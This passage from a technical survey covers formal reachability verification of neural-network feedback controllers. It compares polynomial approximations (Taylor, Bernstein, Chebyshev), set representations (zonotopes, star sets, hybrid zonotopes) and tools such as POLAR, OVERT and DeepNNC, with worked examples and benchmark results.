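The other method divides the box into cells and measures |π − p| at the centre of each cell. Neither π nor p can change by more than L times the distance moved, so adding L times the cell's diagonal covers every other state in the cell. Smaller cells bring the bound closer to the true error, but the number of cells needed rises steeply with the dimension. For a box 0.1 wide and a network with L = 10, limiting the added term to 0.01 takes about 20,000 cells in two dimensions and 1.6 billion in four.

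Both bounds depend on a good estimate of L. Huang and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the bounds for the individual layers, which can give a value far above the network's true constant. For one controller of a pendulum on a cart, the product was 874.5, and the error bound became too large at the tenth control step. They then trained a new network to imitate the old one, with a penalty on L. The new network's product was 14.7, and its enclosures were much tighter. They did not bound the difference between the two networks, so the proof holds only for the new one.

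A later version, ReachNN*, speeds up the computation with a graphics processor. Fitting one polynomial to the whole network still becomes impractical beyond a few inputs, and later tools work with the network's internal structure instead.

### Working through the network layer by layer

An early tool had already followed the network's structure without fitting anything. Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues published Verisig in 2018. It rewrites a sigmoid or tanh network as a hybrid system, a model that combines differential equations with instantaneous jumps. The translation relies on a property of the sigmoid function σ. For a neuron with input z, the function y(t) = σ(tz) satisfies

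y′ = z·y(1 − y),  y(0) = 1/2

and at t = 1 it equals σ(z). Solving this equation over one unit of artificial time therefore gives the neuron's output exactly. Jumps apply the weights between layers, and an existing solver for hybrid systems can process the network together with the plant.

The translation introduces no ε, but the solver still has to enclose the solutions of all these equations, which introduces error. Huang and colleagues add that the translated system can become prohibitively large and that the method excludes ReLU networks. They ran Verisig and ReachNN on twelve sigmoid and tanh controllers. Each tool proved the required property for six controllers, four of which were the same, so the exact translation did not lead to more proofs in that test.

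Verisig 2.0 abandons the translation and passes Taylor models through the network one layer at a time. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) extends this approach. For each layer, it multiplies the incoming Taylor model by the layer's weights and finds the range of each neuron's input. It then fits a polynomial in one variable to the activation function on that range and substitutes the Taylor model into it. After the last layer, the control action is again a polynomial in the initial state plus a remainder. Because each fit involves only one variable, POLAR does not need the grid of samples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

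For each layer, POLAR tries both Taylor and Bernstein polynomials and keeps the kind that leaves the smaller remainder after substitution. It compares these remainders because the polynomial with the smaller fitting error may magnify the incoming remainder more. Unlike Verisig 2.0, POLAR can handle ReLU networks. A ReLU has no derivative at its corner, so POLAR uses the lowered Bernstein polynomial from the worked example there.

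POLAR's other addition, the symbolic remainder, limits wrapping inside the network. Suppose the Taylor model entering the first layer has a box I as its remainder. The layer multiplies I by its weight matrix W₁ and then by a diagonal matrix Q₁ of the fitted polynomials' linear coefficients. The result, Q₁W₁I, is usually a slanted shape. Ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic encloses it in a new box, the next layer slants that box, and the excess grows with each layer. POLAR instead stores I and the matrices separately. After two layers, it forms the product Q₂W₂Q₁W₁ and applies this single matrix to the original box.

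A symbolic remainder can prevent the growth seen with the rotating square in the section on error growth. If each of eight layers rotated the remainder by 45°, ordinary arithmetic would make the box 16 times as wide. With a symbolic remainder, the box would keep its original size because the product of the eight rotations is a full turn.

Each layer adds a new error box, and POLAR must also update the stored matrices for all the earlier boxes. The work therefore grows quadratically with the number of layers, whereas without symbolic remainders it grows linearly. The method also covers only the linear part of each fitted polynomial, and the other terms still turn the incoming remainder into an interval.

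At the network's output, POLAR encloses the whole symbolic remainder in an ordinary interval, so the plant solver cannot use the dependence of the control action's remainder on the state's remainder. In the one-dimensional loop above, losing this dependence made the remainder grow by a factor of 1.5 per step. Keeping the remainder symbolic only inside the network does not prevent this loss.

Huang and colleagues tested POLAR on a quadrotor with twelve state variables and three control inputs, controlled by a sigmoid network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. By the fourth control step, the remainder that Verisig 2.0 computed for the network's output had reached 10^15, while POLAR completed 50 steps. On a smaller problem, controlling the attitude of a rigid body with six state variables, POLAR's enclosures stayed close to the simulated trajectories for 30 steps, while Verisig 2.0 crashed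 after a few. The two tools also fit the activation functions differently, so the symbolic remainder may account for only part of this gap. In 2023 the group released a successor, POLAR-Express, which keeps the layer-by-layer scheme but passes Taylor models through ReLUs more precisely and processes the neurons of a layer in parallel.

### How wide a set a Taylor polynomial can cover

The Taylor polynomials of tanh failed on [−2, 2] because tanh, although smooth on the real line, becomes infinite at the imaginary points ±iπ/2. These are its singularities nearest to 0, at a distance of about 1.57. Adding terms to the Taylor polynomial makes it more accurate at points closer to 0 than this, which include all of [−1, 1], but less accurate at points further away, such as the ends of [−2, 2].

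Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, derive from this a limit on verification with Taylor polynomials. Suppose that the input of a function may lie up to w on either side of a central value m, and let d be the distance from m to the nearest singularity. They prove that a Taylor polynomial of high degree N can keep ε within a small tolerance only if w is at most about

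d · tolerance^(1/N)

As N increases, this limit approaches d but never passes it. The proof assumes that the nearest singularities are a pair of simple poles off the real line, as they are for sigmoid and tanh.

For a sigmoid gate σ(x/τ), which switches more sharply the smaller τ is, the distance is

d = √(m² + π²τ²)

It is smallest at m = 0, so a sharp gate leaves the least room in the middle of the switch from one controller behaviour to another.

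A Chebyshev polynomial avoids the limit because it matches the function at N + 1 points spread over the whole set, with more of them near the ends. For singularities directly above and below the centre, each additional degree divides the error by roughly

ρ = d/w + √(1 + d²/w²)

This number is greater than 1 for every w, so a high enough degree can cover a set of any width. The required degree grows roughly in proportion to w/d. For tanh, the cubic Chebyshev polynomial has an error of 0.008 on [−1, 1] and 0.071 on [−2, 2], which is worse but still usable.

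Xie and Alanwar also measured the errors of three kinds of polynomial for the sigmoid on [−4, 4], where w = 4 exceeds d = π:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 6 × 10^(−11) |

Bernstein polynomials converge slowly as their degree increases. POLAR can switch to them, which should protect it from the worst Taylor errors on wide sets, but raising the degree should not make them much more accurate.

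With a tolerance of 10^(−6) and the set centred on the switch, a Taylor polynomial of degree 16 covers the sigmoid up to w = 1.4, and a Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree covers it up to about w = 2.7. At degree 32, the limits are 2.1 and 5.1. The Chebyshev limit passes π near degree 20, and from there on Chebyshev polynomials cover sets that no Taylor polynomial can cover to this tolerance.

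### What the change of polynomial does for a closed loop

Xie and Alanwar built two versions of one reachability tool that differ only in whether they use Taylor or Chebyshev polynomials. They tested them on an oscillator whose damping contains the term 1/(1 + x²) and on another whose damping depends on a sigmoid gate. Both state variables had to stay between −3.2 and 3.2 for 100 steps and end between −0.5 and 0.5. From a moderate initial set, both versions proved this for both systems. From a larger one, with both versions at degree 4, the Taylor enclosure blew up at step 17 for the first oscillator and step 21 for the second, giving a verdict of "unknown", while the Chebyshev version proved both specifications.

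The initial sets in this test lay in a narrow range. For these two families of systems, the largest initial set that the Chebyshev version could handle was only 1.09 to 1.22 times as wide as the Taylor version's. Neither oscillator contains a neural network. For TORA with a neural controller, the ratio was 1.34 with a sigmoid network and 1.67 with a tanh network. However, the Taylor version failed only after Xie and Alanwar enlarged the benchmark's published initial set 76-fold for the sigmoid network and 108-fold for the tanh network. At the published size, the two enclosures agreed to eight digits.

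Part of the apparent advantage in the first experiments came from a loose bound on the Taylor error. In those experiments, the ratios for the oscillators were between 1.33 and 1.38. Xie and Alanwar later found that their Taylor bounds for the gates were 9 to 30 times the true error. When they tightened these bounds, the ratios fell to their present values. How carefully a tool computes ε can therefore matter as much as which polynomial it uses.

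The proofs also cover less than those of ReachNN or POLAR, which enclose the solutions of the plant's differential equations. Xie and Alanwar verify a discrete-time system, in which the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, a standard numerical formula, computes the plant's next state. They describe how to add a bound on the difference from the continuous system, but do not include one in their experiments.

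For some systems a change of polynomial cannot help, or can help only a little:

- If the equations contain only polynomials, the tool has nothing to approximate. In 280 paired runs on two such systems, the two versions returned identical enclosures.
- Sines, cosines and exponentials have no singularities at any finite distance. For these functions, the Chebyshev polynomial can extend the width covered by a factor of at most about 2. On a pendulum the measured gain in the initial set was 7 to 16 per cent.
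- A singularity on the real line, such as the one in the law of gravity at zero distance, always lies outside the set. Taylor polynomials therefore converge at every width, and on an orbit problem the gain was 2 per cent.
- ReLU networks are piecewise linear and have no such singularities. The ratio was exactly 1 for a closed loop with a ReLU controller, and on individual ReLU layers the Chebyshev version did slightly worse.

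Even where singularities matter, the way the tool stores its remainders limits the gain. At degree 4, a Chebyshev polynomial can reduce the error bound for a single function by a factor of 16, but on the two oscillators the tool could handle initial sets at most 22 per cent wider. Both versions enclose the accumulated errors in an axis-aligned box at every step, and the wrapping effect enlarges that box with either polynomial. At degree 8 and above, both versions failed at about the same initial width on the gated oscillator, although simulations showed its true reachable set shrinking towards a point.

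## Set shapes that keep the link between state and control

A more accurate polynomial helps little if the tool then encloses its errors in a box. The shape of the stored set determines which relations are kept from one step to the next, and this matters most where two programs exchange sets. NNV analyses the network with star sets and leaves the plant to CORA, which uses zonotopes. Each exchange adds the conversion error described earlier, and the network analyser also returns a set of control actions without recording which state leads to which action. Schilling and colleagues show the effect on a benchmark where a network steers a unicycle. NNV's enclosures quickly lost precision, and the program ran out of memory before it finished.

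Each shape handles some operations exactly and needs an enclosure for others:

| Shape | What it stores | Exact for | Approximate for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | two limits per coordinate | activation functions, intersections | maps that mix coordinates |
| Template polytope | one limit in each of several chosen directions | intersections | maps that turn or bend its faces |
| Zonotope | a centre and generators | affine maps, sums of sets | activation functions, intersections |
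| Star set | the same, plus linear conditions on the coefficients | affine maps, intersections | curved functions, and ReLUs unless the tool splits the set |
| Polynomial zonotope | generators multiplied by products of coefficients | polynomial maps | activation functions |
| Hybrid zonotope | a star set in which some coefficients can only be −1 or 1 | affine maps, intersections, unions, ReLUs | curved functions |

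An activation function maps a box exactly onto another box because each neuron acts on a single coordinate, but the new box has no link to the input. Some papers use constrained zonotopes, which are star sets whose coefficients lie between −1 and 1 and satisfy linear equations. Star sets and constrained zonotopes can both describe any bounded polytope.

### One control step with a zonotope

A zonotope with centre c and generators g₁ to g_p is the set

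Z = { c + ζ₁g₁ + … + ζ_p g_p : −1 ≤ ζ_j ≤ 1 }

When an affine step maps x to Wx + b, a zonotope's centre c becomes Wc + b and each of its generators g becomes Wg, without any error. The zonotope therefore keeps its exact size in the rotating-square example, where the box became 16 times as wide.

An example is a cart with position p and velocity v. At each step, the position changes by v and the velocity changes by the control action u = −max(p + v, 0), which comes from a single ReLU neuron. The cart starts with p = 1 + ζ₁ and v = ζ₂, so the initial zonotope is a square. The neuron's input is z = p + v = 1 + ζ₁ + ζ₂, which lies between −1 and 3.

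Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give the usual rule for a ReLU whose input ranges from −a to b. The tool replaces the ReLU by a line with slope b/(a + b), raises the line by ab/(2(a + b)), and allows an error of the same size in either direction. Here the slope is 0.75 and the error is 0.375, so for some new coefficient ζ₃

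max(z, 0) = 0.75z + 0.375 + 0.375ζ₃ = 1.125 + 0.75ζ₁ + 0.75ζ₂ + 0.375ζ₃

The next state is

new position = 1 + ζ₁ + ζ₂
new velocity = −1.125 − 0.75ζ₁ + 0.25ζ₂ − 0.375ζ₃

The old velocity contributes ζ₂ and the control action contributes −0.75ζ₂, so most of this term cancels. The zonotope bounds the new velocity between −2.5 and 0.25, while the true range is −2 to 0. A tool that added the separate ranges of v and u would get −4 to 1.

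### Cutting the number of generators

Each unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input can be positive or negative, adds a generator. The pendulum controller with two layers of 25 units could add up to 1,000 generators in 20 steps, although the pendulum's state has only two coordinates. Tools therefore limit the zonotope's order, the number of generators per coordinate. A common method of order reduction, which Antoine Girard published in 2005, keeps the generators that a box would approximate worst and encloses the rest in a box, which needs only one generator per coordinate.

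After a second step of the cart, the zonotope has four generators:

position = −0.125 + 0.25ζ₁ + 1.25ζ₂ − 0.375ζ₃
velocity = −1.53 − 0.87ζ₁ − 0.33ζ₂ − 0.2ζ₃ − 0.47ζ₄

The first step's error, ζ₃, now affects both coordinates because the velocity has changed the position. If the tool keeps the first two generators, it encloses the last two in a box that extends 0.375 in position and 0.67 in velocity. This increases the set's area from 10.5 to 10.8, or about 3 per cent. Enclosing all four generators in a box would increase it to 14.

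The box also needs two generators, so this first reduction saves none, but from the third step on, reduction keeps the total at four. The drawback is that the tool can no longer cancel the two occurrences of ζ₃ against each other. The next step tilts the new box, and the next reduction encloses it in another box. Order reduction therefore limits the wrapping effect to the smaller generators but does not remove it. A higher limit on the order makes the set tighter but the computation slower.

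### Converting between Taylor models and zonotopes

A zonotope cannot store a Taylor model's curved terms exactly, and most zonotopes with more generators than coordinates cannot be converted exactly to Taylor models. Schilling and colleagues identify an exception, the structured zonotope. It consists of a box plus as many generators as there are coordinates, and these generators can point in any direction. In the conversion, these generators become the linear part of the Taylor model, and the box becomes its remainder.

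In that example, the structured zonotope stores the first coordinate as 2 − 0.5a + 0.4b with an error of up to 0.3 in either direction. Converting this back to a Taylor model adds no further error.

The second idea is to keep the original Taylor model of the state. At each control step, the tool converts a copy of it into a zonotope and passes the copy through the network. It then reduces the order of the result, converts only the control actions into a Taylor model, and attaches them to the original model of the state. This preserves the nonlinear terms that relate the state variables to each other. However, the actions appear to get their own coefficients, so the method may still lose part of the link between a state and its action.

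The implementation, in the JuliaReach toolbox, was the first to analyse all seven problems of the 2021 verification competition. On the unicycle problem, it was faster than Sherlock, the tool that fits polynomial rules. JuliaReach took 93 seconds and Sherlock took 526, partly because Sherlock repeats its analysis for each of the network's two outputs. On TORA, however, the zonotope enclosure of the network was so coarse that JuliaReach had to split the initial set into many pieces, and it took 2,040 seconds, compared with 30 for Sherlock.

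Sherlock diverged on a double pendulum with two control outputs and an airplane with six, while JuliaReach finished in 4 and 29 seconds, respectively. Schilling and colleagues had to add a ReLU to the output of both controllers because Sherlock requires one. The altered controllers violate the original specifications, so the two tools are compared here only on their enclosures and running times.

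### Following the ReLU more closely

The cart's zonotope includes neuron outputs down to −0.75, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. A star set can exclude these negative values by storing the neuron's output y as a new coefficient with three conditions: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ 0.75(z + 1). These inequalities describe the smallest triangle that contains the ReLU's graph for inputs between −1 and 3. Every query takes more computation with a star set, because finding the range of a coordinate requires solving a linear program, whereas a zonotope only requires adding up absolute values.

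A star set can also represent the ReLU exactly if the tool cuts the set at z = 0 and continues with both pieces. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018) presents this approach with ordinary polytopes. The number of pieces grows, as in any exact computation, so a tool eventually has to merge them. Kochdumper and colleagues report that early tools merged them into convex hulls or boxes, often with large overapproximations.

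A polynomial zonotope bends the set and avoids cutting it. Kochdumper and colleagues give this example in two dimensions:

x₁ = 4 + 2a + b + 2a³b + e
x₂ = 4 + 2b + 2a³b

with a, b and e between −1 and 1. The coefficients a and b occur in several terms and record how the coordinates depend on each other, while e occurs once and represents an independent error. To pass such a set through a network, the tool approximates each neuron by a quadratic polynomial, evaluates the polynomial exactly, and adds the approximation error.

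For the cart's neuron, their formula gives the quadratic 3(z + 1)²/16. Its error interval is 0.52 wide, compared with 0.75 for the line. If the neuron's input range were symmetric about 0, the quadratic would be the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial of the previous section, and its error interval would be half as wide as the line's. A smaller error in the neuron does not guarantee a narrower result, as the ranges for the cart's new velocity show:

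| Method | New velocity | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges for v and u | −4 to 1 | 5 |
| Polynomial zonotope, quadratic | −2.33 to 0.44 | 2.77 |
| Zonotope | −2.5 to 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Star set, triangle | −2.5 to 0 | 2.5 |
| Star set, split in two | −2 to 0 | 2 |

Quadratic approximations also make the set's description grow quickly. A set with ten coefficients and only linear terms can have 65 terms after one layer and 1,000 after two, not counting the new error terms. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore recommend order reduction after each layer of a deep network. Another option is linear approximations, which do not multiply the terms.

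### Choosing the directions of a polytope

A template polytope is the set of all x with c_i·x ≤ d_i for a list of directions c_i. A box is a template polytope whose directions are always the coordinate axes. For fixed directions, the tightest limit d_i is the largest value of c_i·g(x) over the current set, so the quality of the enclosure depends on how well the directions suit the true set.

Entesari and Fazlyab derive the directions from the loop itself. Suppose the rows of a matrix C are the directions of the current polytope and a layer computes y = Wx + b. If W is invertible, then x = W⁻¹(y − b), so the faces of the result have the directions CW⁻¹. For the rotating square, this rule rotates the directions with the square, so the polytope fits exactly at every step. If W is not invertible, they use its pseudo-inverse, which is only a heuristic for layers that reduce the number of dimensions.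 After each ReLU layer, they add the directions that correspond to y_i ≥ 0, because the ReLU may have cut the set at y_i = 0.

The number of directions grows with every layer, so the method discards one of any two that lie within about 11° of each other. It then computes the limits for every step directly from the initial set, which also reduces the accumulated error. The reported gain in tightness therefore combines the effects of two changes.

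On a linear model with two state variables, position and velocity, the method's enclosures were considerably tighter than those of two earlier tools, especially at later steps. The method solved 74 optimisation problems in 10 seconds, while the other tools solved four per step and took between 1 and 6 seconds. On a quadrotor model with six state variables, the method solved 426 optimisation problems over 12 steps in 214 seconds, while one earlier tool took 19 seconds and the other 2,170. Entesari and Fazlyab warn that the method may not extend to many more dimensions, because it solves each problem by splitting the initial set and the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

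### Many pieces in one description

Hybrid zonotopes represent a set with many pieces without listing them. If m of the coefficients can only be −1 or 1, each combination selects one constrained zonotope, and the set is the union of up to 2^m of them. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) uses this to compute the exact reachable sets of a linear plant with a ReLU controller. The algorithm tracks which coefficients of the control action come from the state, so it can add the state and control terms without treating them as independent. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) calls this property the memory of zonotopes and gives it as the reason the shape suits closed loops.

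With exact sets, a tool can get a definite answer on safety by solving a mixed-integer linear program that checks whether the reachable set and the unsafe set share a point. The difficulty is then in solving this program rather than in storing the set, and solving it can take exponential time. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verification tool that includes hybrid zonotopes, reports that hybrid zonotopes work only for small networks so far.

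The size of the set's description depends on how the tool builds it. The 2022 algorithm cuts the set at each unstable ReLU, sets the negative values to zero and forms the union of the two halves. The union keeps a separate copy of the two-valued coefficients for each half and adds one more, so m coefficients become 2m + 1. Starting from none, ten unstable ReLUs can produce 1,023.

In March 2026 the same researchers published a method with much slower growth in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026). The method intersects the set with an exact description of the ReLU's graph, so each unstable ReLU adds four ordinary coefficients, one two-valued coefficient and three equations. The networks are recurrent, meaning they carry internal values from one time step to the next. To preserve the dependencies over the whole horizon,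 the method stores each possible initial state together with the state it leads to at step t.

The number of two-valued coefficients becomes a problem over a long horizon even when it grows linearly, so Zhang and Xu let the user limit it. Their tool estimates the input range of every neuron at every step. It gives an unstable ReLU with an input between −a and b the score ab/2, which is the area of the triangle around its graph. The tool represents the ReLUs with the highest scores exactly, up to the limit, and replaces the others with their triangles. Raising the limit never loosens the enclosure, which becomes exact once the limit reaches the number of unstable ReLUs.

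Zhang and Xu tested the method on two carts connected by springs and dampers, with a recurrent network of four units in place of the plant and another of eight units as the controller. The number of unstable ReLUs rose from three at step 2 to nine at step 5. Nine two-valued coefficients can distinguish up to 512 pieces, but they add only 36 ordinary coefficients and 27 equations to the initial description. The sets were exact with a limit of nine two-valued coefficients and visibly larger with a limit of two. The networks were small and the horizon was short. The sets are exact only for the trained networks, because the network that replaces the plant is a surrogate and they do not include a bound on the difference between the two.

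### ReLU loops and smooth loops

A ReLU controller with a linear plant produces reachable sets with flat faces and inward corners. Hybrid zonotopes and split star sets can describe these sets exactly when few ReLUs are unstable. For larger networks, star sets with triangle relaxations or adaptive polytopes are more practical. If the plant is nonlinear, neither flat-sided shapes nor hybrid zonotopes remain exact, and polynomial zonotopes or Taylor models combined with zonotopes suit the closed loop better.

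A set shape that can represent a corner has no advantage for smooth controllers, such as sigmoid and tanh networks. For these networks, Goubault and Putot's tool *RINO* propagates one zonotope through both the network and the plant without conversion, so the shared coefficients preserve the link between state and action. In their comparison on twelve benchmark configurations, RINO was 39 to 501 times as fast as Verisig 2.0. The tools' final enclosures were of similar width overall, although either tool's could be more than 1.5 times as wide as the other's in a single coordinate. RINO does not support ReLU networks, for which Goubault and Putot consider the approach less natural because it would add excess.

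Preserving the link between state and control does not prevent error from accumulating inside the plant solver. When Goubault and Putot reduced the solver's time step from 0.05 to 0.01 on a two-variable oscillator with a tanh controller, the final enclosure became about twice as wide in one coordinate and four times as wide in the other. Smaller steps make the Taylor expansion more accurate, but the tool then encloses the set more often, which adds error as it did with the rotating square.

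## Enclosing the set less often, or in smaller pieces

Most of the tools discussed so far store a new set at least once per control step. A tool can instead keep the equations of several steps and enclose only the final result, so the wrapping effect occurs less often. It can also divide the set and enclose each piece separately. Both methods can tighten the result without a more complex set shape, but they multiply the amount of computation.

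### One step, several steps or the whole horizon

Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, distinguish concrete from symbolic analysis. In a concrete analysis, the tool encloses R_1 in a box, starts again from this box to enclose R_2, and so on. In a symbolic analysis over m steps, it writes down m copies of the loop's equations, with the output of each copy as the input of the next. It then looks for the extreme values of each coordinate i of the last state:

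maximise and minimise x_{m,i} subject to x_0 ∈ X_0 and x_{k+1} = g(x_k) for k = 0, …, m − 1

Writing out the copies is called unrolling. There is no box between the copies, so if the tool represents g exactly, every intermediate state lies on a real trajectory from X_0.

One-shot analysis computes every R̂_k directly from the initial set. Hybrid-symbolic analysis unrolls for a number of steps, encloses the result in a box, and unrolls again from there. The square that turns by 10° per step shows what this gains, because the width of its box after a full turn depends on how often the tool encloses it:

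| A new box after every | Width after a full turn, relative to the true set |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 200 |
| 4 steps | 22 |
| 6 steps | 6.5 |
| 12 steps | 2.5 |
| 36 steps | 1 |

The interval can also happen to match the rotation. With a new box every 9 steps, the square makes a quarter turn between boxes and fits each one exactly.

A longer chain gives the tool a larger problem to solve. Over 100 steps, a concrete analysis solves 100 problems, each with one copy of the controller. A one-shot analysis of all 100 sets also solves 100 problems, but the problem for step k contains k copies, so the largest contains 100 and together they contain 5,050.

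### How OVERT builds its chain of equations

OVERT analyses discrete-time plants, mainly with ReLU controllers. It converts the loop into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. A ReLU network is already piecewise linear, so the plant is the main difficulty.

OVERT first breaks the plant's equations into single operations by naming the intermediate results. For example, sin(x² + y − log z) becomes v₁ = x², v₂ = log z, v₃ = v₁ + y − v₂ and v₄ = sin v₃. It rewrites a product xy as exp(log x + log y), after shifting both factors into a positive range. Each nonlinear function that remains has a single input.

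The tool encloses each of these functions between two piecewise-linear curves. Where the function bends upwards, as x² does, the upper curve joins points on the graph with straight lines and the lower curve consists of tangents. OVERT places the joints to minimise the area between each curve and the function. For the upper curve, the function's slope at each joint then equals the slope of the line through the two neighbouring joints. For x², the joints are evenly spaced, and a segment of width h leaves a gap of at most h²/4. On [−1, 1], one segment leaves a gap of up to 1, while four leave at most 1/16. Sidrane and colleagues used enough segments to keep the relative error below 2 per cent.

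A ReLU y = max(z, 0) with −a ≤ z ≤ b needs one variable s that can only be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ b·s,  y ≤ z + a(1 − s)

The constraints force y = z when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0. Allowing s to take values in between would give the triangle that star sets use. A solver starts from such triangles and fixes the s variables one at a time until the answer is precise enough. The plant's piecewise-linear curves need similar variables. To stay sound, OVERT reports the bound that the solver has proved, which may lie slightly beyond the best solution found.

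Unrolling still requires intermediate boxes. To draw its curves for step k, OVERT needs the range of the state at that step, which it gets from boxes computed one step at a time. If a box is too wide, the same number of segments has to cover a longer range, so the curves fit less closely. However, the next step no longer starts from that box, so most of the excess width does not carry over.

OVERT can also use the program to check safety without computing any reachable set. It adds the unsafe set to the constraints on the last state and checks whether a solution exists. If there is none, the system is safe at that step. If there is one, it may be an artefact of the piecewise-linear curves, so the user has to simulate the original system from the same initial state to see whether the violation is real.

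### Sizes and times in OVERT's benchmarks

Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with NNV, to which they had to add support for discrete-time plants, and with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear constraints on real numbers. The pendulum's controller had two layers of 25 neurons and the TORA controller had three. OVERT unrolled the pendulum ten steps at a time, except for the final five steps, and TORA five steps at a time.

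| Problem | NNV | dReal | OVERT, computing sets | OVERT, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 25 steps | 483 s, not proved | no answer in 12 hours | 99 s, proved | 77 s, proved |
| TORA, 15 steps | no answer in 12 hours | 12,655 s, proved | 232 s, proved | 79 s, proved |

For the first 20 steps of the pendulum, the dimensions of NNV's sets were up to three or four orders of magnitude larger than those of OVERT's. The sets then grew to a size of about a million and no longer contained the true states. Sidrane and colleagues suspect that numerical errors caused this. If so, an enclosure that grows large enough can become unsound as well as useless. On TORA, splitting the set at the ReLUs left NNV tracking nearly two million polytopes by step 8.

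A comparison within OVERT isolates the effect of enclosing less often. For a pendulum controller with two layers of 50 neurons, the concrete analysis took less than four minutes, but its boxes were too loose for a proof. The hybrid-symbolic analysis proved the property in just under twelve minutes. It solved 22 one-step problems, two ten-step problems and one five-step problem. That is 47 copies of the loop, compared with 25 for the concrete analysis, so the time grew faster than the number of copies.

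The gain was smaller on other systems. On the cruise control, hybrid-symbolic sets were only modestly tighter, which Sidrane and colleagues attribute to the control loop itself. On TORA and a car model, they had to enclose the set more often to keep the optimization programs manageable. The car's reachable sets did not intersect the goal region, which proved that the controller does not reach its goal within the ten steps.

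Most of the computation time comes from the unstable ReLUs. If u of them remain in each step, m unrolled steps contain u·m of the corresponding variables s, with up to 2^(u·m) combinations. A solver can rule out many combinations together, but the worst case remains exponential. OVERT took more than 18 hours on a TORA controller with three layers of 100 neurons, even though it unrolled only five steps at a time. Answering the direct question for the same controller took less than nine minutes, but this leaves no sets for later use, so each new safety question requires a new run.

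The weights of a network, as well as its number of neurons, affect how long the computation takes. Sidrane and colleagues retrained a small TORA controller with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and its reachable sets became significantly faster to compute. They did not study how the penalty affects the quality of control.

### A hundred steps at once with linear bounds

A tool can avoid the exponential cost by bounding the unrolled loop with linear functions, as CROWN does for a single network. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) use this approach for one-shot analysis over 100 steps in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*. Their planners are neural networks, often with millions of parameters, that generate a whole path from inputs such as an image or an instruction. Verification tools can handle only a few hundred neurons, so Nath and colleagues take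 one path from the planner, hold it fixed, and train a small network to follow it. This tracking controller has two hidden layers of 8 neurons in most of the tests. The software then treats 100 copies of the controller and plant as a single function of the initial state and the disturbances.

Computing the bounds took 101 seconds for a wheeled robot. It took 123 seconds for a flying robot with six state variables and 2,153 seconds for one with twelve, both with the initial set split into four pieces. In each case the computed sets avoided the obstacle and ended in the goal region.

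One-shot analysis removes the boxes between steps, but the linear bounds still introduce an error at each unstable ReLU and each nonlinearity in the plant. These errors pass through all the later copies, so the size of the network limits this approach too. When Nath and colleagues applied it directly to a planner with 756 neurons, the enclosure grew without bound while the simulated trajectories stayed close together.

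Their proof covers the tracking controller on one fixed path, for all the initial states and disturbances considered. It does not cover the planner, which may generate an unsafe path next time. Of 126 paths from one planner, 78.5 per cent were safe when the robot executed them directly and 94.4 per cent when the tracking controller followed them. To guarantee safety in operation, Nath and colleagues build a library of verified paths, and the robot follows the one closest to the planner's latest path.

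In one test, a million random simulations produced seven collisions, whereas the computed enclosure overlapped the obstacle straight away. An overlap is a useful warning, but without a simulated collision the verdict would have been "unknown".

### Unrolling by simulation

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) presents DeepNNC, a tool that treats the state at a chosen time as a function φ of the initial state. DeepNNC evaluates φ by simulation, without writing out any equations. It needs a Lipschitz constant l of φ to draw conclusions about the states reached from initial states between the samples.

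Suppose there is one uncertain coordinate between 0 and 1, φ is 1 at the left end and 2 at the right, and l = 3. Between the ends, φ cannot fall below

(1 + 2)/2 − 3 · (1 − 0)/2 = 0

and could reach this value only at x = 1/3. DeepNNC therefore simulates from 1/3 next. If φ is 0.8 there, the same formula gives a lower bound of 0.4 on both sides of the new point. The minimum now lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and the tool continues until this gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance. It finds the maximum in the same way.

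When n coordinates are uncertain, DeepNNC nests their searches inside one another, so searching k points per coordinate requires k^n simulations. A longer horizon makes each simulation longer but adds no boxes or binary variables.

The weak point is l. Zhang and colleagues prove that φ has a Lipschitz constant. Over a control step of length t they bound it by

(L_u·L_n·t + 1)·e^(L_x·t)

where L_n is the network's constant and L_u and L_x are the plant's constants for the action and the state. These factors multiply from step to step. With L_u = L_x = 1, L_n = 10 and steps of 0.1 s, the bound is 2.2 after one step and about 2,800 after ten, far too large for an efficient search. DeepNNC therefore estimates l from the steepest slope between its samples, multiplied by a safety factor greater than 1. If φ is steeper somewhere between the samples than this estimate allows, the computed limits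 may exclude reachable states. Zhang and colleagues call the method sound, but the proof assumes that l is large enough, and a finite number of samples cannot establish that.

On six benchmarks with small controllers, DeepNNC took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds. It was on average 37 times as fast as Sherlock, 56 times as fast as Verisig 2.0 and 768 times as fast as ReachNN*. These times are for computing the set at one chosen moment, so a proof for every step would take longer.

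DeepNNC's sets were also smaller in area than Verisig 2.0's, by 63 and 77 per cent on the first two benchmarks and by 4 to 8 per cent on two others. Their area was still about twice that covered by 1,000 simulated trajectories on most benchmarks, and 26 times on the first (7.8 against 0.3). DeepNNC bounds each coordinate separately, so a thin slanted set would explain the ratio of 26 even if every bound were accurate.

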